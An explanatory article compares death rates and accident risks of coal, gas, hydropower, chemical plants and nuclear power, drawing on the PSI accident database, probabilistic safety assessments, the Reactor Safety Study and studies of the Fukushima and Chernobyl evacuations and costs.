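At the European rate, a coal plant producing one gigawatt all year would cause about 216 deaths annually, and a gas plant about 25. A reactor of the same size would cause 0.25 using the lowest death toll, 1.7 to 2.7 under LNT and 5.6 at the upper limit. The reactor figures are averages over all reactors and many years. Almost every reactor will cause no accident deaths, while a coal plant causes deaths every year. Henneman and colleagues linked ten American coal units to more than 5,000 deaths each over 22 years. Each unit's total is over twice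 the toll of Fukushima, including the evacuation.

### Accidents alone

Most of the deaths in these comparisons come from smoke, but special rules for reactors exist mainly to prevent accidents. The PSI database allows accidents to be compared separately. It covers the whole supply chain, from the mine or well to the waste, and its analysts usually define a severe accident as one with at least five deaths. Burgherr and Hirschberg's *Accident Risks in the Energy Sector* lists 1,860 such accidents between 1969 and 2000, with 81,258 immediate deaths, 89 per cent of them outside the OECD. An update by Burgherr and colleagues for 1970 to 2005 lists 2,368 accidents and 90,374 deaths.

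| Energy chain | Deaths in OECD countries, 1970–2005 | Deaths elsewhere, 1970–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 2,123 | 29,816 |
| Oil | 3,338 | 17,990 |
| Natural gas | 1,204 | 1,366 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 1,875 | 2,610 |
| Hydropower | 14 | 30,007 |
| Nuclear (immediate deaths only) | 0 | 31 |

Few of the fossil-fuel victims died at a power station. More than 95 per cent of those in the coal chain died in mines, mostly in gas explosions. Most oil deaths happen in transport. In the worst case, a tanker collided with a crowded ferry off the Philippines in 1987, killing 4,386 people.

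The record has large gaps. China accounts for 1,363 of the coal accidents, and 818 of those occurred from 1994 to 1999, the six years for which PSI had the Chinese industry's own yearbooks, so many earlier accidents must be missing. The threshold of five deaths also excludes smaller accidents. Burgherr and Hirschberg report that more than 6,000 people a year were dying in the Chinese coal industry, only about a third of them in severe accidents. *Profiling technological failure and disaster in the energy sector* (Sovacool, Kryman and Laine, 2015) presents another database, which covers eleven energy sources over 140 years but lists fewer than half as many accidents as PSI found in 36 years.

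From 1994 to 1999, severe accidents in the Chinese coal chain killed 6.3 people per gigawatt-year, or about 0.7 per TWh. Burgherr and Hirschberg put the OECD rate about forty times lower, at roughly 0.02 per TWh, which is about the same as the lowest nuclear rate. In rich countries, then, nuclear power's advantage over coal comes almost entirely from cleaner air rather than from a better record on large accidents.

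PSI's cost estimates support the same conclusion. Burgherr and Hirschberg value the deaths from severe accidents in the OECD coal chain at 0.0017 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. An earlier PSI study of the Mühleberg reactor in Switzerland calculated an average accident cost of 0.0012 US cents per kilowatt-hour (range 0.0001 to 0.0038). The nuclear figure also includes later cancer deaths and non-health damage, so the comparison is somewhat biased against the reactor.

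Energy sources also differ in whether they kill workers or the public. Workers account for about 99 per cent of the cost of deaths in severe coal accidents in the OECD, compared with about half for oil and a third for natural gas. Dam failures kill almost exclusively members of the public. The early deaths at Chernobyl were all among workers, but most of the projected cancer deaths are among the public. Coal also kills members of the public in normal operation, through air pollution.

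### Counting some deaths and calculating others

PSI's rankings use counts of people who died for coal, oil, gas and dams, but rely on probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) for nuclear power. PSA uses the failure rates of a plant's parts and operators to calculate how often accidents would happen and how many people they would kill.

Up to 2005, only one nuclear accident, Chernobyl, killed five or more people, and it happened in a type of reactor that Western countries do not use. Relying on the record alone would mean either giving OECD reactors a death rate of zero, which is too low, or including Chernobyl, which would make their rate too high.

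But fossil fuels and dams get no such allowance. Their record includes accidents caused by mistakes nobody would have predicted, while a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) includes only the failures its analysts thought of. Coal mines and dams have also become safer since the 1970s, and most of the counts do not adjust for that.

The Fukushima accident, which took place in an OECD country, exposed a further weakness. *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition* (Spada and Burgherr, 2023) used accident records up to 2020 for fossil fuels and hydropower but still took the nuclear rate from an earlier probabilistic safety assessment. The simplified method that the Paul Scherrer Institute described in 2008 assumes that nobody takes protective measures outside the plant, so it overstates deaths from radiation and leaves out deaths from evacuation,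 which accounted for nearly all the deaths at Fukushima.

The same asymmetry works against nuclear power in comparisons of the worst possible accident. Spada and Burgherr found that the EPR, a recent European reactor design, had the lowest average death rate of any source. Older pressurised-water reactors did better than fossil fuels but worse than hydrogen, which was about level with wind. Both kinds of reactor had by far the largest maximum death tolls, but these were calculated worst cases that included later cancers. For the other sources, Spada and Burgherr used the worst accident that had actually happened, which for OECD coal was the 2014 mine disaster at Soma in Turkey, with 301 deaths. They acknowledge that something worse could happen. A worse hydropower accident had already happened at Vajont in Italy, where 1,917 people died in 1963, but it is excluded because the data begin in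 1970.

PSI's averages probably slightly understate nuclear power's risk, and its worst cases make nuclear power look more exceptional than it is. A fairer table would give both recorded and calculated deaths for reactors and for dams.

### Chemical works, fertiliser stores and refineries

A pesticide factory generates no electricity, so deaths per terawatt-hour cannot show whether it is more dangerous than a reactor. Deaths per accident and deaths per site per year apply to both.

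Present data do not show whether the Bhopal or the Chernobyl accident killed more people. The PSI database lists 5,000 deaths from the 1984 leak of toxic gas at the Union Carbide works in Bhopal. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, a review of 105 major industrial incidents between 1971 and 2010, gives 20,000 deaths and about half a million injuries. It uses 4,056 deaths for Chernobyl, so by its figures Bhopal killed about five times as many people. Using PSI's toll for Bhopal and the LNT estimates of 16,000 to 27,000 deaths for Chernobyl, Chernobyl killed three to five times as many people as Bhopal.

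Explosions of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, have been smaller but more frequent. Those at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and Texas City in 1947 each killed more than 500 people, and the one in the port of Beirut in 2020 killed more than 200. Only the Oppau explosion happened at a fertiliser works. The Texas City explosion began on a ship and the Beirut one in a warehouse, so it is hard to say what sort of site to count.

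Deaths per site per year are even harder to compare, because nobody has a reliable count of the chemical sites that could kill thousands. If 1,000 plants as dangerous as the one at Bhopal had each operated for forty years, Bhopal alone would give between 0.13 and 0.5 deaths per site per year. That range includes the 0.25 for a large reactor using the lowest death toll, and is well below the 1.7 to 2.7 under LNT. But the figure of 1,000 is a guess, and if there were 10,000 such plants, the chemical rate would be ten times lower.

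Refineries allow a slightly better estimate. Burgherr and Hirschberg recorded 3,789 deaths in severe accidents in the OECD oil chain between 1969 and 2000, 73 per cent of them in transport. That leaves about 1,000 for the rest of the chain, including offshore rigs. Even if all of them had occurred at refineries, and there were 400 refineries, the rate would be only about 0.08 deaths per refinery per year. The estimate excludes accidents with fewer than five deaths and harm from refinery fumes.

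PSI gives accidents outside the energy sector a lower priority, so its records of them are probably less complete. The evidence shows that the chemical industry has had one accident on the scale of the worst reactor accident, and that a refinery is unlikely to be deadlier per site than a reactor. Whether the average hazardous chemical plant is safer or more dangerous than the average reactor remains unclear from this evidence.

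### Deaths from closing reactors

If coal kills about a hundred times as many people per terawatt-hour as nuclear power, replacing a reactor with coal plants should cause more deaths. Germany shut down more than half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output.

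The first version of the study put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year. It attributed 1,100 extra deaths a year to a rise of around 12 per cent in local air pollution, as the Washington Examiner reported in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. In the published version, Jarvis and colleagues reduced the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The number of deaths may not have fallen in proportion, because the cost also depends on the value they put on each death. But the figure of 1,100 comes from a draft, and people who quote it seldom mention the revision.

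If the estimate is right, the closures prevented more deaths than they caused only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had an accident with Fukushima's toll more than once every two years, or one with Chernobyl's LNT toll more than once every 15 to 25 years. If the true number is a third as high, the intervals become about six years and 45 to 75 years. Few critics of nuclear power put the risk from German reactors that high. An accident would also have costs besides deaths, but Jarvis and colleagues found in 2019 that even the largest estimates of the savings on accidents and waste were far below $12 billion a year.

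A more serious objection is that the study compares the phase-out with a Germany that kept its reactors and changed nothing else. A government could have closed coal plants first, or built wind farms fast enough to fill the gap. Wind power causes 0.04 deaths per TWh, so replacing nuclear power with it would have caused almost no deaths. If the phase-out won renewable energy support that it would otherwise have lacked, some of the deaths should be weighed against lives saved later. The annual toll should also shrink as Germany burns less coal. The deaths result from replacing reactors with coal, so a phase-out in a country with little coal to burn would not cause them.

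After the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors stopped and utilities burned imported fossil fuel instead. That fuel was expensive, so electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people responded by using less electricity, and more of them died during very cold weather. The study did not look at air pollution. In a 2020 summary, Neidell and colleagues compared these deaths with the accident's toll of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They wrote that if their results held for the whole country, the deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that toll within four years, which implies at least about 340 deaths a year.

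The claim relies on extending the results to the whole country, and on a count of evacuation deaths that is little more than half of the later official figure of 2,313. At 340 a year, deaths from cold would take up to seven years to exceed that figure. The abstract of the version published in 2021, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but omits the statement that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. A heating subsidy might have prevented many of the deaths from cold while the reactors stayed shut. However, the study doesn't count any deaths from the extra smoke, so the shutdowns could have caused more deaths than it found.

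## Estimating the chance of a reactor accident

For a world fleet of 400 reactors, past accidents suggest a major accident about every 25 years, while probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) suggests one every 2,500 years. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) gives both figures. The difference affects any comparison that takes nuclear power's accident risk from a PSA, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's comparisons do.

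### How a safety assessment works

A PSA begins with an initiating event, which is anything that disrupts the plant, such as a burst pipe, a fire or the loss of the grid connection. Analysts then draw an event tree, which branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether the system works. They get the probability at each branch from a fault tree, which traces a failure, such as a lack of backup power, back to the stuck valves, flat batteries and human mistakes that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to know their failure rates fairly well.

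A hypothetical reactor loses its grid connection once every ten years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If those failures are independent, both generators fail one time in 2,500. A pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can then cool the fuel for eight hours, until its batteries run down. If the pump also fails, which happens one time in 20, the crew has only an hour to restore power. The crew misses the eight-hour deadline one time in ten and the one-hour deadline one time in two.

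| Generators | Steam pump | Power back in time? | Times per million years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | not needed | not needed | 99,960 | safe |
| Both fail | works | yes | 34.2 | safe |
| Both fail | works | no | 3.8 | core damage |
| Both fail | fails | yes | 1 | safe |
| Both fail | fails | no | 1 | core damage |

Core damage therefore happens 4.8 times in a million years, or about once in 210,000 years. Analysts repeat this calculation for every initiating event and add the results to get the core damage frequency, the yearly chance of core damage at one reactor. This is level 1 of a PSA. Level 2 estimates how often the containment fails and how much radioactivity escapes. If the containment failed in a tenth of these accidents, the invented reactor would have a large release about once in 2 million years. Level 3 adds the weather, the local population and the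 emergency response to estimate doses, deaths and costs.

Real assessments are much bigger. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes the one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, which has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. According to the paper, only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand such models fully.

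Multiplying 1 in 50 by 1 in 50 is correct only if nothing can stop both generators at once. Suppose that one grid failure in 500 comes from a flood that also swamps the generators. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 420, and core damage becomes six times as likely. A third generator would make a total failure fifty times rarer if there were no flood risk, but with that risk it cuts the chance by only about a sixth. If the flood also keeps the crew from restoring power, every such flood ends in core damage, and the frequency of core damage rises to about 1 in 5,000 a year, more than forty times the original answer.

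Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi, where the tsunami flooded the generators. It also flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, but one of Daini's four external power lines survived and the operators prevented core damage. Modern assessments allow for shared causes of failure. Leibstadt's includes 350 groups of parts that could fail together, and it counts earthquakes, fires and heavy rain among the events that could start an accident. But analysts have far less data on extreme floods than on pump failures.

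### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a major accident. Wellock (2021) tells the story in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Sixty people worked on the project over three years. They put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300, according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*

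The executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) stated that events such as fires, explosions, dam failures and air crashes were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than accidents at 100 reactors. In one graph, the curve for the reactors was close to the curve for meteorites. The average person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, against 1 in 4,000 for a road accident.

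These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained that comparable figures for delayed deaths from other disasters did not exist. Counting only early deaths would miss nearly all of Chernobyl's projected toll. The summary mentioned delayed cancers, but chiefly to say they would be hard to detect among ordinary ones.

The summary also put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five either way. The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated". They thought the study had handled failures with shared causes poorly, and they did not accept that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.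 But the study also gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this tended to overstate the risk. The reviewers also pointed out that nobody can prove that an event tree is complete.

The study's reviewers still judged its method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit that experience had already set. The anti-nuclear group WISE International records that the NRC disowned the executive summary and stopped treating the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Even a defence of the study, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, conceded much of the criticism. It argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but that the error bars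 were 13 times too small.

Six months after the Lewis report, a core melted at Three Mile Island. American plants had run for roughly 860 reactor-years by the end of 1979. The Reactor Safety Study's central estimate implied about a 4 per cent chance of a melt by then, and its upper bound about 23 per cent. The accident counted against the estimate but gave some support to the study's method. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the main risks, and at Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect these risks.

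### What the record shows

The world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by the time of Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's study. Some 400 reactors operating since then would have added about 6,000, so the total is now around 20,000. The rate of core damage is the number of accidents divided by this total, so it depends on which accidents are counted.

| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
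|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chernobyl, Fukushima and Three Mile Island | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in those three accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All partial or full core melts at power plants | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Reactors damaged in all nine | 11 | 1 in 1,800 |

The nine accidents come from a list by the physicist Thomas Cochran, leaving out the one at an experimental reactor in Idaho. Some damaged only a little of the fuel.

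Core damage frequency is measured per reactor, so a comparison with PSA should count Fukushima three times. An estimate of how often an accident will happen somewhere in the world should count it once. It should also count once when judging how far to trust the rate, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns and they are not independent evidence. Wheatley and colleagues divided five damaged reactors by 15,000 reactor-years and got a rate of 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, with a 95 per cent range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The real uncertainty is wider, since that range treats the five as independent.

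A 2008 US industry report used PSAs to put the average core damage frequency of US plants at about 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. If every reactor in history had run at that rate, the chance of three or more core-damage accidents by now would be less than 1 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, it would be about one in three. The record therefore rules out the 1 in 50,000 rate for the whole fleet since the 1950s, but the report described US plants in 2008, after decades of improvements.

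Ignoring differences between reactors can produce alarming estimates. Two months after Fukushima, an engineer and an economist wrote in a French newspaper that a nuclear accident in the European Union within thirty years was a statistical certainty. They divided the number of destroyed reactors, four, by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by 143 reactors and 30 years to get 1.2. This is the expected number of accidents, and the corresponding probability of at least one is about 70 per cent. Even that estimate assumes that a French reactor today is as likely to explode as the average reactor since the 1950s, including Chernobyl.

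Reactors have become safer. Four of the nine accidents on the shortened list happened before 1970, when few reactors were running, and all four involved early sodium-cooled or gas-cooled designs. Near misses provide more evidence, because meltdowns are so few. For each event at an American plant that might have led to core damage, Wheatley and colleagues took an estimate of the chance that it would have, then added up these chances and divided the total by the number of reactor-years. The rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. From 1980 onwards it averaged roughly 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, and they think the present rate is below 1 in 10,000 and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 at the best plants.

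That agrees with current PSAs, though the check is only partly independent because the chances come from PSA models. The NRC's models had also missed 30 per cent of the significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the method gives about 1 in 700 if it includes the events at the two Fukushima plants, and 1 in 7,000 if it does not. The lower rate is close to western Europe's, but it omits the kind of accident that assessments had missed. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95 per cent of the risk to external causes, so a rate that excludes them is a poor measure of the total.

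### How much should one accident change the estimate?

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested how much Fukushima should change the estimated rate of core melts. They used Cochran's full list of ten core melts, counted Fukushima once, and fitted four models.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has never changed | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| The same, combined with a 1990 PSA | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | up 8% |
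| The rate has fallen steadily | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years count for more | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44 times |

The first model assumes a constant rate, so a tenth accident barely changes its estimate. The second treats the PSA as an extra 10,000 reactor-years with one accident, so its estimate changes just as little. The third assumes a falling rate. By 2010 the early accidents have almost no effect on its estimate, and a new one is unexpected. The fourth gives each past year less weight than the one after it, so a new accident can outweigh decades without one.

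Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the fourth model because safety improvements spread slowly through a fleet of long-lived plants. They call the increase tenfold in their abstract, but it is 44-fold in their results. Tenfold is easier to believe, since an annual chance of 1 in 510 per reactor would mean nearly one core melt a year among 433 reactors. They defend a large increase because Fukushima exposed faults that other plants may share: the operator ignored newer evidence about tsunamis, and the regulator was too close to the industry. That is a good reason to raise the estimate, but it rests on knowing why the accident happened, since ten accidents are too few to show which model is right.

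### When a few accidents dominate the total

Counting core melts gives a minor one the same weight as Chernobyl. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) instead measured accidents by their cost. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014, at reactors and elsewhere in the nuclear fuel cycle, and added up the costs of damage, clean-up, evacuation and lost output, plus $6 million for each death. Events that cost at least $20 million became less frequent after Chernobyl, falling to about one a year.

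The costs of these events have a heavy tail, meaning that a few events account for most of the total. Since 1980, the chance that an event costs more than x million dollars has been roughly (20/x)^0.55. A loss ten times as large is only about 3.5 times as rare, so the biggest losses contribute most of the expected cost. Fukushima, at $166 billion, accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 events.

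With a tail this heavy, the average loss has no limit unless something caps the largest possible loss. If nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, the average event costs $1.5 billion, although half of those since 1980 cost less than $77 million. The average rises to $5.4 billion if the worst case is ten times as costly as Fukushima, and to $20 billion if it is a hundred times as costly. A short record is not enough to locate the cap, and an average calculated from one will usually be too low because the record contains no very large event. Including Fukushima raises the average of the 174 events from about $0.6 billion to $1.6 billion.

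In a later paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) expanded the dataset to 216 events. They estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, if 388 reactors keep running and nothing has improved since 2011. They also argued that the very largest accidents are "dragon kings", larger than expected even from a heavy-tailed distribution, because beyond some point an accident runs out of control. The evidence for this is thin, since in the 2015 analysis it rested on four large releases of radioactivity and three large losses.

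The dataset has weaknesses. Five of its 15 costliest events were at Sellafield, a British site that reprocesses fuel, and two were at Rocky Flats and Kyshtym, which made material for nuclear weapons. We can learn little about power stations from these events, but all seven happened before 1980, so they did not affect the estimated tail. North America has three times as many events per reactor-year as western Europe, perhaps only because English-language sources report more of them.

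A more serious problem is that an accident's cost depends on the response as well as on its severity. The third-largest loss, $15.5 billion at Tsuruga in Japan in 1995, appears to be the sodium fire at the Monju prototype reactor, which released no radioactivity. Fukushima cost five times as much as Chernobyl in this dataset, though Chernobyl released more radioactivity and probably killed far more people. The heavy tail is therefore good evidence about financial losses but not about deaths.

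It also does not prove that nuclear power is too expensive. About one such event happens each year, so the average costs per event are also roughly the yearly costs for the world's reactors. Those reactors generate about 2,500 terawatt-hours a year, so even $20 billion a year would add less than one cent to the cost of a kilowatt-hour.

### Can anyone check the numbers?

The American manufacturer Westinghouse puts the core damage frequency of its AP1000 reactor at 1 in 2.4 million. In *Empires built on sand*, Downer and Ramana (2020) argue that nobody can know such a number. Engineers normally learn how reliable a machine is by watching it in service. Near-identical copies of a successful airliner fly tens of millions of hours, so a fatal flaw soon appears in the record. Two crashes within five months revealed such a flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had certified as safe.

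Reactors are too few and too varied for engineers to measure the chance of an accident from operating experience. To be 95 per cent sure of the estimated rate of core damage for the AP1000, they would need about 7 million reactor-years without core damage, or 18,000 years from 400 identical reactors. They therefore have to infer the rate from tests of parts and from models of how the parts interact. Downer and Ramana argue that the models would have to be almost perfect at such extreme levels of reliability, because a small error could matter more than all the failures the models include.

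People can also dismiss each accident as an exception. After Fukushima, commentators blamed a freak tsunami, Japan's weak regulator or a 1960s design. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) counters that a similar tsunami struck the same coast in 869, and that reports of regulatory failings come from every country with reactors and a free press. Dismissing the accident as unique also assumes that engineers have foreseen everything else. But less than six months after Fukushima, an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna plant harder than its designers had allowed for.

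North Anna's reactors did shut down safely, however, which is part of the engineers' answer. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that risk assessments assumed fewer mistakes by workers than experience showed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by describing how American reactor safety had relied on layers of protection and on margins that designers made large to allow for uncertainty. A plant with such margins can be safe even if nobody can calculate exactly how safe. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at Leibstadt, accept that PSA is better for comparing designs and finding weak points than for stating the total risk.

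Downer and Ramana are right that figures like 1 in 2.4 million cannot be verified, but their argument is weaker against 1 in 10,000, which 20,000 reactor-years of experience can roughly test. They also go too far in claiming that whatever makes a reactor's reliability unknowable must also make the reactor unreliable. A designer who does not know how high the next flood will be can still make a reactor safer by building its flood wall higher than seems necessary. How a regulator should act when the model itself may be wrong is a separate question.

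### Chemical plants and dams

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) spread from nuclear power to other industries with similar safety concerns, according to a summary from the publisher Taylor & Francis. Assessments of chemical plants are usually simpler than those of nuclear plants. Analysts often take a standard leak rate for each type of tank or pipe from industry records, then model how far the gas or blast would reach. Chemical companies have paid close attention to near misses for longer than nuclear companies have, at least in Europe, where the Seveso directive on industrial accidents has emphasised them since 1982. Wheatley and colleagues want a similar law for nuclear plants.

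Many dams have no calculated failure rate. Their engineers design the spillway to carry a chosen extreme flood and inspect the structure, although some owners now use event trees in which panels of experts estimate the probabilities. The world has more than 50,000 large dams, which together accumulate more years of operation in six months than reactors have in seventy years. But dams differ so much in height, material and setting that their average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk of any one dam. Downer's objection therefore applies to dams and chemical works too, because nobody can confirm by observation that a particular one will fail less than once in 100,000 years.

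Dams also have a heavy tail. The Banqiao failure accounts for an even larger share of hydropower deaths than Fukushima does of nuclear costs.

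## Evacuation, lost land and who pays

Radiation from Fukushima has killed very few people, but more than 160,000 left their homes, and the Japanese government puts the cost of the accident at 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion. Even counting deaths linked to the evacuation, the death toll is lower than that of the 1987 ferry collision off the Philippines.

### Harm that a death count misses

The Chernobyl Forum concluded in 2005 that damage to mental health was the largest public health problem the accident had caused. After Fukushima, 14.6 per cent of the adult evacuees who answered the prefecture's first health survey reported severe distress, against about 3 per cent of Japanese adults in normal times. Many of the evacuees had also been through an earthquake and a tsunami, so the nuclear accident can't account for all of the distress.

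Farmers and fishermen lose income even when their produce is clean. *Recovery, Revitalization* (Makino, 2026), a briefing by Japan's reconstruction minister, reports that inspectors tested 74,813 samples of Fukushima rice from the 2024 harvest and found none above the legal limit for caesium. Yet five of the 55 countries and regions that had restricted Japanese food still did so in November 2025.

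Some losses from a nuclear accident go uncompensated. For example, a shopkeeper outside the evacuated area whose customers have moved away may have no claim. Nuttall, Ashley and Heffron (2017), in *Compensating for severe nuclear accidents*, describe a discussion among eleven British experts on nuclear insurance, law and regulation. The insurers took "loss" to mean the sum due under a policy, while the regulators meant something wider. The discussion raised the possibility that uncompensated losses could exceed compensated ones.

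Claims that reach court can also bring little. A group of 221 evacuees sued the state and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), for 2.9 billion yen. In September 2026 an Osaka court cleared the state and ordered TEPCO to pay some of the plaintiffs about 90 million yen in total, 3 per cent of the claim (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). The plaintiffs said they would appeal.

### People moved and land closed

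| | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| People who left at first | 116,000 in 1986 | more than 160,000 |
| People moved in later years | 220,000 to 230,000 | few |
| People still displaced | nearly all who survive | about 22,600 in May 2026 |
| Area closed at first | about 2,800 km² | about 1,650 km², or 12% of the prefecture |
| Area closed now | about 4,800 km² in Ukraine and Belarus | about 300 km², or 2.2% of the prefecture |

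The closed area around Chernobyl grew as surveyors found contamination outside the original 30-kilometre circle. The authorities also took about 14,800 square kilometres of farmland and forest out of production, three times the area of today's exclusion zones. Farmers have since returned to some of that land.

Japan instead cleaned up contaminated land. According to *エネルギーを巡る状況と主な対策*, a survey by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the government had lifted every evacuation order outside the most contaminated zones by March 2020. The evacuated town of Futaba had no residents until August 2022. Contractors stripped the topsoil from fields and gardens, and the Reconstruction Agency's *Overview of the Accident at TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* records that they had moved 13.38 million cubic metres of soil and other waste to storage near the plant by December 2022. The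 soil and waste are supposed to leave the prefecture eventually.

Reopening a town does not bring back everyone who lived there. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that 22,600 people are still displaced, about 82 per cent of them outside Fukushima prefecture. After fifteen years, many evacuees have jobs and schools elsewhere.

### What three disasters cost

METI's *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023) gives the latest official estimate of Fukushima's total cost, 23.4 trillion yen. The ministry's earlier estimates were 6 trillion yen in 2011–12, 11 trillion in 2013 and 21.5 trillion in 2016.

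| Disaster | Cost | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 23.4 trillion yen (about $160 billion) | Compensation 9.2 trillion, decontamination 4 trillion, soil storage 2.2 trillion, dismantling the reactors 8 trillion | Most decontamination in the worst zones, which the state pays for separately; fuel to replace the lost electricity |
| Deepwater Horizon | About $65 billion by 2018 | BP's spending on clean-up, compensation, restoring the environment and fines | Payments by BP's partners and contractors; losses nobody claimed for |
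| Bhopal | $470 million in 1989 | Union Carbide's settlement with the Indian government | Most of the harm to health; cleaning up the site |

The 8 trillion yen for dismantling the reactors is closer to a budget than an estimate. TEPCO's recovery plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (原子力損害賠償・廃炉等支援機構; 東京電力ホールディングス, 2026), identifies about 5.4 trillion yen of past and expected spending so far. It also allows 12 to 15 years just to prepare for removing the melted fuel from one reactor. By April 2025, workers had extracted two samples weighing less than a gram in total, out of an estimated 880 tonnes.

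The Bhopal figure is the amount the victims' government accepted, which is a poor measure of how bad the disaster was. Half a million people were injured, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each. India later asked its Supreme Court for about $1 billion more from the company and lost in 2023. At $6 million per death, the value Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used for nuclear accidents, PSI's 5,000 deaths would be worth $30 billion and the higher count of 20,000 would be worth $120 billion, not counting the injuries. Fukushima's 2,300 deaths would add about $14 billion to its bill. Far more money was paid out for Fukushima than for Bhopal, but Fukushima may not have done more harm.

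Deepwater Horizon is the better comparison because a rich country made a solvent company pay. It cost about 40 per cent as much as Fukushima, though part of that was fines, which the Fukushima total doesn't include.

### When is moving people worth it?

Relocation costs money and shortens some lives while it protects others from radiation. Philip Thomas, a British professor of risk management, and his colleagues developed the J-value (J for "judgement") to weigh the two. They assume that a person's quality of life depends on income and on the years left to enjoy it:

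Q = G^(1 − ε) × X

G is yearly income, X is remaining life expectancy, and ε measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ε is 0.9, losing 1 per cent of income is only a tenth as bad as losing 1 per cent of one's remaining years. A safety measure lowers G, because somebody has to pay for it, and raises X. Spending is justified until the two effects on Q cancel out. For small changes, and without discounting the future, that happens when the cost per person reaches

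maximum cost = G × (gain in life expectancy) ÷ (1 − ε)

The J-value is the actual cost divided by this maximum. Above 1, the measure takes more from people than it gives them.

Suppose relocation costs £100,000 per person, the average income is £30,000 and ε is 0.9. If moving away adds one month to life expectancy, the most it is worth spending per person is £30,000 × 1/12 × 10, or £25,000. Relocation costs four times that (J = 4), so people should stay. It would break even at a gain of four months, or eight months if ε were 0.8, so the answer depends a good deal on ε, which economists can only estimate roughly.

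A person would have to avoid a dose of about 440 mSv to gain four months of life expectancy, assuming a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert and fifteen years of life lost per fatal cancer. Japan ordered people out of areas where they might receive 20 mSv in the first year. The dose rate falls as caesium decays and sinks into the soil, so a lifetime there would have meant a total dose of several times 20 mSv, well short of 440 mSv.

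Thomas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2017 with much more detailed data. They found that relocation was justified for between 26 and 62 per cent of the roughly 115,000 people moved from around Chernobyl in 1986, and for none of the 220,000 moved from 1990 onwards. They also found no justification for the long-term relocation of the 160,000 people who left the Fukushima area. They recommended that governments use relocation sparingly, if at all.

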